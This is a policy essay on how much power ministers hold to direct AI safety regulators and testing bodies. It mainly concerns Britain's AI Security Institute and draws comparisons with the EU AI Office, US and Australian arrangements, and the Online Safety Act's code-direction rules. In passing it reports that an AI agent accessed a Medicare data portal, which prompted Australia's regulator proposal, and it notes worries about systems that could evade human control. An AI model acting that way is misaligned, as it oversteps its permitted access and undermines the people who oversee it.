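# Executive power to direct AI regulators and the transparency safeguards it needs

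## How ministers and regulators are related

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over how firms or people behave in some field, such as banking, water supply or broadcasting. In *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines regulators by their authority under statute to impose obligations through licences, approvals, inspections and enforcement. A minister is the politician in charge of a government department. The equivalents in the United States are the president and the heads of departments. The legislature passes the statute, a minister's department usually oversees the regulator, and the regulator applies the law to particular firms.

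Ministers' power to tell regulators what to do varies from one statute to the next. A direction is a formal instruction from a minister that a regulator must by law follow. A direction power is the statutory provision that lets the minister give one, including its grounds, limits and procedure. Governments now have to decide what direction powers to hold over AI regulators, especially those that oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can draw on decades of practice in other fields. Britain alone has around 90 regulators, according to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024). Some are executive agencies, some are departments without a minister, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a statutory corporation. A regulator's legal form is a poor guide to how much control ministers have over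 it, because that depends on the legislation behind each body.

### Why some regulators stand at a distance

Stuart Hudson, a former official at two British regulators, told the Lords committee that putting decisions beyond direct political control is "unusual" in a democracy. He said governments do it anyway because they want long-term stability and want to keep industry from lobbying ministers for favours.

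The case for stability rests on credible commitment. Suppose a cable costs £100 million to lay and £2 million a year to run, and investors will pay for it if it earns £12 million a year. Before the cable exists, the government does best to promise a price that yields £12 million. Once it is built, the owner cannot dig it up and sell it elsewhere, and will keep it running for anything above £2 million. A minister facing an election can then cut the price, please customers and still have a working cable. Investors foresee this, so even if the government's promise is sincere, they stay away or ask for a higher return to cover the risk. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Majone (1996) argued on this ground in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* that democracies need "non-majoritarian institutions",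 bodies that exercise public power without answering directly to voters.

The remedy is to give the decision to people who do not face election. In *Same, But Different*, Gilardi (2007) argues that delegation makes a policy credible only if the agent is not prone to the same changes of mind and the politician has no opportunity to influence the agent's decisions. This is unusual, since people normally choose agents who share their goals, whereas here the agent is useful because it can refuse. A power to direct the regulator therefore weakens credibility even if no minister ever uses it, because firms will allow for the chance that one might. How much it does so depends on the grounds for using it. If ministers can use the power only in a war, a promise about prices stays almost as credible as before, but if they can use it to impose "government policy", the promise has very little credibility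 left.

Governments also have a more selfish motive for delegating. Gilardi's *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) describes coalitions that fear losing office and delegate so that their successors cannot easily undo their policy. *Does OFCOM remain independent?*, from the charity Carnegie UK Trust, describes the same choice more favourably, as self-restraint that the party in power will be glad of in opposition. This restraint protects against politicisation, the use of a regulator for the partisan or personal aims of those in office.

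This reasoning was developed for privatised utilities and needs some adjustment for AI safety. Regulators of food, medicines and the environment have on average less legal protection from ministers than utility regulators do, as the theory predicts, because they have fewer nervous investors to reassure. An AI safety regulator is mostly like the food and medicines regulators. The government is promising the public that the regulator will stop a firm from releasing a dangerous model, even when the release would be popular or good for investment. As with utilities, ministers are tempted to break the promise because the gains arrive during their term, while the harm comes later or falls on somebody else. But the public cannot punish a broken promise by withholding investment, as a utility's investors can. A government therefore suffers less for breaking this promise, which makes legal protection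 more useful but also makes governments less willing to grant it.

The counterargument, from democratic accountability, is that people who make policy should answer to voters for it, and regulators make a good deal of policy. An energy regulator, for example, chooses between groups of customers when it decides how much of the cost of new infrastructure to add to today's bills. Charles Randell, a former chair of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, told the Lords committee that regulators lack the democratic legitimacy to settle questions such as which consumers lose access to a service. Another witness said that the public "can't vote out bad regulators". Voigt reports in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* that critics go further, accusing such bodies of promoting technocracy at the expense of democracy, and that some political scientists hold them partly responsible for the rise of populists.

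Parliament, rather than ministers, can exercise elected control over regulators. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill*, accept that elected people should set a regulator's objectives, but argue that Parliament should do this and leave day-to-day implementation to the regulator. Andreas Kokkinis, a legal academic, similarly told the Lords committee that if the government of the day ranks the objectives, it can use the ranking to micro-manage the results. But legislatures set objectives badly. The committee found that Parliament and government had given some regulators many duties with no clear order of priority, and a minister can set that order faster than Parliament can pass a new Act.

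Ministerial control also has to be public to count as accountability, because voters can judge a minister only for instructions they know about. If an instruction stays private, the minister controls the decision while the regulator takes the blame, and accountability does not justify the power.

The commitment argument is strongest for individual cases, where a favour to one firm does the damage, while the accountability argument is strongest for broad goals and who bears their costs. Many proposals divide the work roughly this way, giving strategy to ministers and operations to regulators. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned the committee that the line between strategy and operations is "inherently blurred".

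### Six instruments, from weakest to strongest

Ministers can steer a regulator in many ways short of issuing a direction. The methods below are ordered by legal force, meaning how little discretion the law leaves the regulator once the minister has acted.

1. Appointments and budgets. The minister chooses the chair or board and settles some or all of the funding. The regulator's legal duties in any given case stay exactly as they were. The influence works through who sits on the board and what they fear losing. For the OECD, the nomination of candidates is the critical moment, more than the formal appointment, because it can happen out of sight, and yearly budgets give ministers an easier lever than budgets that run for several years.

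2. Non-binding guidance. The minister writes a letter, publishes a "steer" or makes a speech. The regulator may set it aside. Some regulators reply in public with a statement of how they intend to meet the government's expectations. In practice the label can mislead: of 48 regulators that answered an OECD survey in 2015, 12 received formal statements of expectations, and 8 of those 12 described them as binding or as influencing what they did.

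3. Priorities that the regulator must take into account. A statement of strategic priorities is a published government document of this kind. The regulator must consider it and should be able to explain a departure from it, but need not obey it. The duty is heavier than it sounds. As Woods and colleagues point out about statutory guidance, the regulator has to weigh, in every area the guidance touches, whether to apply it, which takes time and can change the outcome.

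4. Power to approve or reject codes. A code of practice sets out how firms can meet a legal duty, and the regulator usually drafts it. Under this power the regulator must submit the draft and cannot bring it into force without the minister's consent. The minister can block the text but cannot, by this power alone, write it. A sensible regulator will of course draft what it expects to pass. John Penrose, then a Conservative MP, told the Lords committee that a habit of ministerial sign-off multiplies "the number of points of access for lobbyists".

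5. Binding general directions. The minister lays down a policy for a whole class of cases, and the regulator must carry it out. It still decides how the policy applies to each firm.

6. Binding directions about one firm. The minister names the result, for example that the regulator must grant a licence or drop an investigation, and the regulator must produce it. Its own view of the evidence no longer affects the outcome.

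New Zealand's *Crown Entities Act 2004* sets out much of this scale in a single statute, sorting public bodies by how independent they are of ministers. The table combines the Act's rules on policy directions with the rules on removal, as the country's Public Service Commission summarises them for ministers.

| Type of body | Who can remove board members | What the body must do if a minister directs it on government policy |
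|---|---|---|
| Crown agent | The minister, at discretion | Give effect to the policy |
| Autonomous Crown entity | The minister, for a justifiable reason | Have regard to the policy |
| Independent Crown entity | The Governor-General, for just cause, on the minister's advice and with the Attorney-General consulted | Nothing, because the minister has no such power unless another Act grants it |

New Zealand law uses the word "direction" for both of the upper rows, so an autonomous entity can receive a "direction" that it need only consider. In the two columns on the right, the bodies that ministers cannot instruct are also the ones whose members they cannot easily dismiss. Removal protection is a legal rule that ministers can dismiss the head of a body only for stated causes, such as misconduct. A ban on directions has little practical value without it, because a minister can replace a head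 who refuses to comply.

The New Zealand table omits the sixth instrument because the Act does not authorise it for any type of body. Under section 113, a minister may not use the Act to require a particular act or result in respect of a particular person, or to direct a function that a statute makes independent. Even the most protected bodies can be given general administrative instructions. The finance and public service ministers can jointly order all of them to support a common approach across government, for instance on shared digital services, but each order must apply to a whole category or type of body, or to a group of at least three with something relevant in common.

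Ministers can influence regulators without giving them legally binding directions. New Zealand's Public Service Commission tells ministers that formal directions are likely to be infrequent, because ministers prefer voluntary compliance and their other tools work well. If a country's ministers never issue directions, its regulators may be very independent, or they may already do what ministers want.

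### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from political control that the law gives a regulator. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides without that control in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, explain how researchers measure both. To measure formal independence, researchers read the statute and score four things: the terms on which the head and board hold office, the regulator's obligations to politicians and whether anyone can overturn its decisions, its control of money and staff, and its powers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) applies the same approach to AI oversight bodies, on a scale from no specified independence to a strong statutory guarantee combined with rule-making and enforcement powers.

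Measuring a regulator's actual independence takes fieldwork to find out how often officials and politicians meet, how partisan the nominations are, who really shapes the budget, and how many people move between the regulator and politics. Gilardi and Maggetti also count independence from the regulated firms. The lack of that independence is called capture, where a regulator or minister serves the industry's interests instead of the public's.

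A regulator's independence in practice differs from its independence in law because no legislature can write down every obligation a regulator will have over its life, and watching its every decision would cost too much. Custom and personality fill the gaps. Across 16 European regulators, independence in law and in practice had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told the Lords committee that independence is as much a matter of culture and behaviour as of formal powers, and "in a constant process of negotiation".

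The wording of a direction power still matters, because formal rules are the part that legislators control. But the case for abolishing such powers is complicated by the fact that a minister without one can still telephone the regulator, and those calls are not published. Penrose approved of strategic guidance for this reason, as a way to make interference rarer and easier to see, though he added that ministers do not always use it and that the letters are often impenetrable. Whether a published power replaces private pressure or adds to it is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between countries.

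### What is different about AI

Frontier AI changes quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), the chair and two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update between editions because a yearly report could not keep up. The 2026 edition, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow rapidly while evidence about risks emerges slowly. A statute that fixes detailed safety rules will soon be out of date, so leaving every choice of objectives to Parliament looks worse here than it does for water or rail. Someone needs power to adjust the rules between Acts, but the speed of change alone does little to settle whether that should be the minister or the regulator, which could adjust them just as easily through its codes.

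Few firms build these models, which blurs the difference between the fifth and sixth instruments. A direction to relax testing for models above a certain size is general in form, but it may benefit only two or three companies, and everyone involved will know which ones. In such a market, New Zealand's bar on directions about "a particular person or persons" would be easy to get round. Any limit on directions about single firms has to take into account whom a general direction affects in practice.

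Much of the evidence is also sensitive. A test that shows how a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network may itself be useful to an attacker. Ministers receive intelligence that a regulator may never see, which is a good reason to let them intervene. It is also the reason they will most readily give for using a national security exemption, which lets a minister withhold a direction or its reasons where publication would harm national security. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) reports that developers often keep control of key information, and that tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use. An outsider could therefore have very little evidence of whether a minister overruled sound technical advice.

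*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, ranks the ability to evaluate general-purpose AI in real settings among the scarcest skills in the field. It proposes concentrating that skill in one institution, independent of vendors and of the parts of government that have staked political capital on AI's productivity gains. British regulators already struggle to hire people with digital skills because private firms pay more. If the few public experts work for the regulator, a minister's department will seldom be able to second-guess their technical findings, which is a good argument against letting it override them. It is also an argument for openness, since hardly anyone outside the regulator could catch the experts' mistakes.

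Most countries, however, are relying on existing institutions to govern AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing AI, only nine of which were dedicated AI regulators. Four in five of the institutions doing this work existed before they had an AI mandate, so they come with whatever powers ministers already had to direct them for other purposes.

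## Who can instruct AI regulators now

Governments created most of the bodies that test frontier models in or after 2023, and put them inside their own departments. A minister needs no direction power over such a body, because its staff are department officials. The minister can instruct them in a meeting or an email, without having to satisfy any legal grounds or publish the instruction. Direction powers exist so that ministers can direct bodies that the law has made separate. When a statute contains one, the public can at least see that the body is separate and where that separation ends.

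### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. No Act of Parliament establishes it, lists its functions or protects its directors from removal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, then the department's secretary of state, signed the foreword to the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the department published.

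The Institute's officials have some protection. The Civil Service Code requires them to base their advice on evidence, and if a minister asked an official to falsify a test result, the official could refuse and complain to the Civil Service Commission. But the Code leaves ministers free to decide what the Institute tests, how much of its testing the public sees, and whether the Institute continues to exist.

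Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, used that freedom on 24 February 2025, when he told both Houses in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that he was renaming the body. He wrote that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department handled elsewhere. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The Institute's published approach to testing in 2024 had covered the effects of AI on society as well as misuse, so Kyle was only partly right to say that the new name better described priorities the team had always had. To narrow the remit of a statutory body, he would have needed an Act or a direction within limits set by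 Parliament. Because the Institute is not statutory, he needed neither, and although he explained the change publicly, he could have made it without telling Parliament.

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the technology department in July 2026. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists the Institute among the responsibilities moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector moved there too. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses Number 10 and core Cabinet Office functions, gained an AI Taskforce to pursue growth and public service reform. So the Institute, which looks for dangers in AI models, now answers to the same ministers as the officials who want the state to use more of them. The US Congress thought a similar arrangement unwise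 for nuclear power, and in 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and licensed reactors.

The move also brought the Institute closer to the prime minister, the one politician who can make other departments act. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham promised the committee that he would publish the letter that afternoon. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's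 Office 2026), he asked the Institute to publish it and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

A blunt technical warning therefore reached the public within a day. But the decision to release it was Burnham's, and the letter suited a speech he was already preparing. If the directors had written that a government programme was unsafe, they could not have counted on him to release the letter, because ministers have no duty to publish the Institute's advice and the Institute has no statutory right to publish it against their wishes.

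Ministers have talked about legislation for more than two years. The King's Speech of July 2024 promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it would shortly consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). When an MP asked that July whether the Institute would get statutory powers, a junior minister made no commitment. The reply, recorded in Clark's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and that departments were giving those regulators "clear strategic direction". That phrase refers to advice and priorities, not legally binding directions.

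By September 2026 the position had hardly changed. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne had evidently heard that Narayan had written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. In the same letter Narayan (2026) said he had not, though he had published an article in *The Times*. Instructions and arguments inside government leave no public record, so a committee chair has to write and ask about them.

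In Britain, older regulators hold the legal power over AI. At least 13 have remits that touch on it and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Each has its own statute and its own rules on ministerial control. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add to these rules a power to direct regulators on national security grounds.

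### What two parliamentary committees recommend

Two committees reported on this arrangement in the autumn of 2026, and they disagree about how much to leave to ministers.

In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the Institute but stresses that it "is not a regulator" and relies on voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to show it a model before release or tell it about incidents, and they can carry on if it disagrees with their assessment of a model's safety. The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework, several of which are missing powers to get access to models, make companies report incidents, and restrict or halt deployment. It also wants definitions of acceptable harm.

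The committee says decisions about which risks society should accept, and about the safeguards, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers informing them. When it lists independence among the gaps, it means independence from the industry, in the form of outside checks on developers' safety claims.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses, reported on 14 September. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, because no single body coordinates the existing ones. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes an independent regulator that could pull systems off the market. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The Bill would ban some uses, along with very powerful systems that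 risk causing widespread harm and could evade human control. A public consultation would settle the exact list. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, went further, saying in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) that the regulator should "set policy, monitor performance and with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

Sobel would have the regulator make policy, while the business committee would leave the central policy question to ministers. The committee has the stronger case on thresholds, because how much risk of a catastrophe a country should accept in return for faster growth is a question of values, and voters ought to be able to remove whoever answers it. Its formula is much less convincing for single models. Deciding whether a given model exceeds the threshold is a technical judgement, and it is worth billions to the company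 concerned, so ministers who make that decision will hear from lobbyists. The committee's summary covers both "risks" and "safeguards" with one phrase, and a government drafting a bill could read it as support for ministerial control over either.

The human rights committee prefers to put broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes of practice that can be updated quickly. This plan also has a weakness, because the regulator's independence from ministers would depend heavily on who approves the codes. A bill could create a regulator with a secure board and a separate budget, and still let a secretary of state decide what its codes contain.

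### Other plans for a British regulator

Some people don't want a new regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, told a Lords debate in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply common principles and balance these against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministerial control would then stay as it is, varying by sector, and nobody would have legal power over the training of general-purpose models.

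Since 2023, Lord Holmes, another Conservative peer, has promoted a bill that falls between that position and a full regulator. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, describes a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate the existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. He cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and found 89% public support for an independent regulator. But the 2023 version of his bill required the secretary of state to create the Authority by regulations, so a minister would have drafted the rules on its independence.

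The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning the AI Security Institute into an independent regulator with power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The proposal, which predates the reorganisation, would have placed the regulator "under" the technology department. Its independence would depend on what "under" means, which could be anything from a yearly budget settlement to daily orders.

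ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would also have the minister regulate some areas directly, without needing to direct a regulator. The secretary of state would decide which suppliers of computing power to monitor and write the precautions that developers must take to avoid building dangerous skills into their models. The bill would make it a crime to develop a system able to overpower the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

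The draft does make the minister explain the rules. Before making them, the secretary of state would have to lay before Parliament a "precautionary assessment", which means presenting it formally and so normally making it public. The assessment would have to set out:

- the threats that the precautions address, including how regulated work could lead to them;
- how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk;
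- the evidence that the precautions are adequate together;
- the evidence that they restrict no more than the threats require.

The minister would have to review the assessment at least every six months. Few existing direction powers require such detailed reasons, and a legislature could attach the same duty to directions given to a regulator. The weakness is that the minister writes both the assessment and the rules. Parliament would receive the assessment, but few MPs could tell a sound threat model from a poor one. The duty would work much better if an independent technical body had to publish its opinion with the assessment.

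The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, has argued for a more gradual approach. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, and raises the possibility of giving secretaries of state interim powers while the science matures. Interim powers would be quick to introduce, but they tend to last, and a minister who holds them has little reason to hurry a bill that would give them away.

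All these plans leave open who decides what "safe AI" means, a question the Ada Lovelace Institute put to the government in August 2025 (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025). The term has no settled meaning. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are, and notes that the government had taken the phrase to cover both accidental and deliberate harms. A minister who controls the definition can steer a regulator without giving it a direction. Kyle did something close to this when he removed bias from the AI Security Institute's description.

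### The European Union

The European Union passed a detailed statute, the AI Act, in 2024. But the AI Office, which applies it to the most powerful models, is part of the executive, like its British counterpart. The Office sits in the European Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, and the Act defines it as a function of the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to the Office.

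The commissioner in charge can therefore instruct the Office through the ordinary chain of command. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, an official who thinks an order is irregular can object in writing. If a higher superior confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is manifestly illegal or breaches safety standards. This small safeguard creates a written record, but the record stays inside the Commission. National governments cannot instruct the Office in this way, because the EU treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. Governments and companies can still lobby a commissioner.

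The Office's largest decision so far concerned the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code under chairs appointed by the Office and delivered it on 10 July 2025. Under Article 56, the Office and the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, assess whether such a code is adequate and must publish their assessment. The Commission may then approve the code by an implementing act, a binding measure that gives it general validity across the Union. The Commission and the Board completed the first step on 1 August 2025, when they found the code adequate.

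Signing the code is voluntary, but it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, so the finding mattered commercially. If the Office had judged the code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The drafters were formally independent of the Commission, but they knew who would assess their text and what could happen if it failed. The duty to publish the assessment is an advantage over the British arrangement, although it does not cover the conversations that took place before the assessment.

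The Act is stricter for national authorities, at least in its wording. Article 70, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify those products. These authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties.

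The EU's data protection regulation is stricter than the AI Act, requiring national authorities to act with complete independence and forbidding them to seek or take instructions from anybody. In 2010, in a case against Germany under an earlier law with similar wording, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German states could not subject their data protection authorities even to ordinary government supervision. Article 70 of the AI Act leaves out both the word "complete" and the ban on instructions. The Act's drafters knew of the ban, since they applied it to the scientific panel of experts who advise the Office.

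A national ministry could therefore argue that Article 70 allows it to give an authority general instructions on priorities, so long as the authority decides individual cases itself. A court might disagree, but the argument is open here, unlike in data protection law. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought to reduce the separation between regulators and the executive further. It would have made the AI Office, a Commission department, the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, taking those cases away from authorities with a legal duty of independence.

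### The United States

The American equivalent of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it, four months after the British institute changed its name. The president appoints the commerce secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at will, so the chain of command from the White House to the center is short. The White House can give instructions by executive order, such as the December 2025 order against state AI laws, or in a less formal document.

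The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is an example of the less formal kind. In it, the White House listed "recommended policy actions" for each department. One was for Commerce to have NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and reduce the risks of AI systems. Another was for the Center to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. That September, the Center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included such tests.

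The president's control over the framework has a legal limit. A statute Congress passed in 2020 requires NIST to develop the framework and lists fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthy AI that NIST has to define. The White House can order changes to the framework's vocabulary, but it cannot lawfully have NIST drop those subjects altogether. Even with a thin statute like this, critics have a text they can check an instruction against, which nobody in Britain had in February 2025. The instruction was also public from the start, because the administration saw it as a promise to its supporters and had good reason to advertise it.

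By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for a frontier AI regulator, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that all three would create the regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
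| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, developer liability, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Placing the AI regulator in the Commerce Department would largely give the president control over it, because its head would work under a secretary whom the president can fire at will. Congress could try to protect the regulator's head from being fired, but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single director of the consumer finance regulator, because the director held significant executive power alone. A single official who could block the release of an AI model would look very similar.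 Moving the regulator out of Commerce would do little to reduce the president's control, since a February 2025 executive order requires even independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review.

Presidential influence would also work differently under each bill. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release its model until the government approved it, so an administration could punish a company it disliked by being slow. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem, but it would let the government block models without binding standards, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever holds office. The SAFE AI Act would give the executive the most control, because it also covers the development of models. Under all three bills, an administration could also favour a company by declining to act. This is harder to detect than a block, because there is no decision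 for a court to review or a journalist to report.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so those laws would remain a check on the president. For example, California's 2025 frontier AI law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, whom Californians elect and the president cannot dismiss.

### Australia

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it wanted an AI safety regulator. The announcement came after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The Act that creates the new body will determine whether a minister could direct it.

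Australian law offers a good model for directing AI regulators. The minister responsible for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which polices companies and financial markets, can direct it on its policies and priorities, but not on a particular case. The minister must first give the commission a chance to discuss the direction, then publish it and lay it before Parliament. None of these rules would apply if the government built an AI regulator inside a department, where it put the AI Safety Institute announced in November 2025.

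### Whether the tester should also enforce

Only the EU gives one organisation the power both to test AI models and to enforce the rules on their developers. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission, of which it is part, can fine the developer. Britain's testing body has no enforcement powers, and politicians there now have to decide whether to keep testing separate from enforcement when they legislate.

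Separating the scientists who test AI models from the regulators could give them better access and make their findings more credible. Companies show the British Institute unreleased models voluntarily, and their engineers will probably be franker with scientists who cannot punish them. A regulator has a reason to keep believing its tests were sound after it approves a model, and to find faults when it wants to prosecute. Congress accepted this argument for transport accidents in 1974, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, fully separate from the department that writes the safety rules.

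Separating testing from enforcement can expose a minister's override. If a testing body publishes its own results and a minister then tells the enforcer to let the model through, anyone can compare the results with the decision. If one body does both jobs, it can change its test report to fit the decision before publishing it. *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024) announced a report that recommended preserving the independence of what was then the AI Safety Institute. But that independence rested only on ministers' habit of leaving the Institute alone, with no formal protection, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show how far that habit can be relied on.

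The main reply is that access should not depend on goodwill. The business committee makes this point about incidents and unreleased models. Byrne gave the prime minister a recent example at the Liaison Committee, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about its safety work. ControlAI proposes making the Institute the regulator because of the same worry. The other difficulty is that few people can test these models well, and a regulator without any of them would have to trust either the tester or the company.

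The argument about access is weaker than it looks, though, because a testing body that is separate from the enforcer need not rely on voluntary cooperation. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence but can only recommend changes to the rules. Parliament could likewise give the Institute a legal right to test models before release and leave fines and bans to another body. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at a September 2026 event in Parliament called for putting the Institute on a statutory footing and for licensing advanced AI. Both proposals are compatible with this division.

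The shortage of skill is the stronger objection, because splitting a small group of experts between two bodies would leave each with fewer. The enforcer could keep a small technical staff to interpret the tester's results without repeating the tests, but it would then depend on the tester being right. The benefit of having two bodies also depends on the tester having its own statutory right to publish. If both answered to the same minister and needed permission to release their findings, the minister could quietly settle any disagreement between them, and the public would be no better informed than with one body.

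## Directions that change a code of practice

If Parliament adopts the Joint Committee on Human Rights' plan to leave the detail of AI law to codes of practice, whoever controls the code will decide which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces against social media companies and search engines, sets out when a minister may change a regulator's code and is the obvious model for a UK AI bill.

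The Act imposes broad duties, such as protecting users from illegal content. Its section *Codes of practice about duties* requires Ofcom to write codes recommending measures that meet those duties. A company may choose other measures, but if it follows the code, the law treats it as having complied with those duties. Deleting a measure is therefore a bigger step than withdrawing advice, because a company can then skip that measure, follow the rest of the code and still have the law's protection.

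### From Ofcom's draft to a code in force

While drafting a code, Ofcom must consult the secretary of state and many others, including children's representatives and experts in emerging technology. Sections 43 to 45 govern the steps after drafting.

1. Ofcom submits the finished draft to the secretary of state.
2. The secretary of state must lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they intend to give a direction. Either House then has 40 days to reject the draft. If neither does, Ofcom must issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later.
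3. If the secretary of state gives a direction, Ofcom must comply. It sends back a modified draft with a document explaining how it revised the text, and publishes that document.
4. The secretary of state may accept the new draft or give further directions. The Act sets no limit on how many.
5. Once satisfied, the secretary of state lays the modified draft and Ofcom's document before Parliament.

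Neither House can amend a code. If MPs object to a minister's change to one paragraph, they can only reject the whole text, and Ofcom must then prepare another draft and submit it to the minister. MPs cannot choose between Ofcom's original and the directed version. If Ofcom and the minister agree that an amendment is minor, it goes through neither consultation nor Parliament.

### The grounds for a direction

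Section 44 (*Secretary of State's powers of direction*) allows a direction only on listed grounds, which depend on the type of code. Under section 45, Parliament's role depends on the ground used. The terrorism and child abuse codes have their own rules.

| Code | Ground | Must the reasons be exceptional? | Parliament's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any code | Compliance with an international obligation | No | Both Houses must approve |
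| Any code except terrorism and child abuse | National security, public safety, public health, or relations with a foreign government | Yes | Both Houses must approve |
| Terrorism or child abuse | National security or public safety | No | Takes effect unless either House rejects it within 40 days |
| Terrorism or child abuse | Public health or relations with a foreign government | Yes | Both Houses must approve |
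| Terrorism or child abuse, after a review that the minister ordered | National security or public safety only | No | Takes effect unless either House rejects it within 40 days |

The last row covers the only case in which a minister can reopen a code already in force. The secretary of state can order Ofcom to review its terrorism or child abuse code. If Ofcom concludes that the code needs no changes, it must explain why in a statement, and the minister then has 45 days to overrule it with a direction that refers to the statement. Parliament receives Ofcom's statement along with the modified code, and the minister can redact parts of the statement only with Ofcom's agreement. This is a good safeguard because it puts the regulator's disagreement on record. Elsewhere in section 44, Ofcom has to explain how it carried out a direction but doesn't have to say whether it agreed with it.

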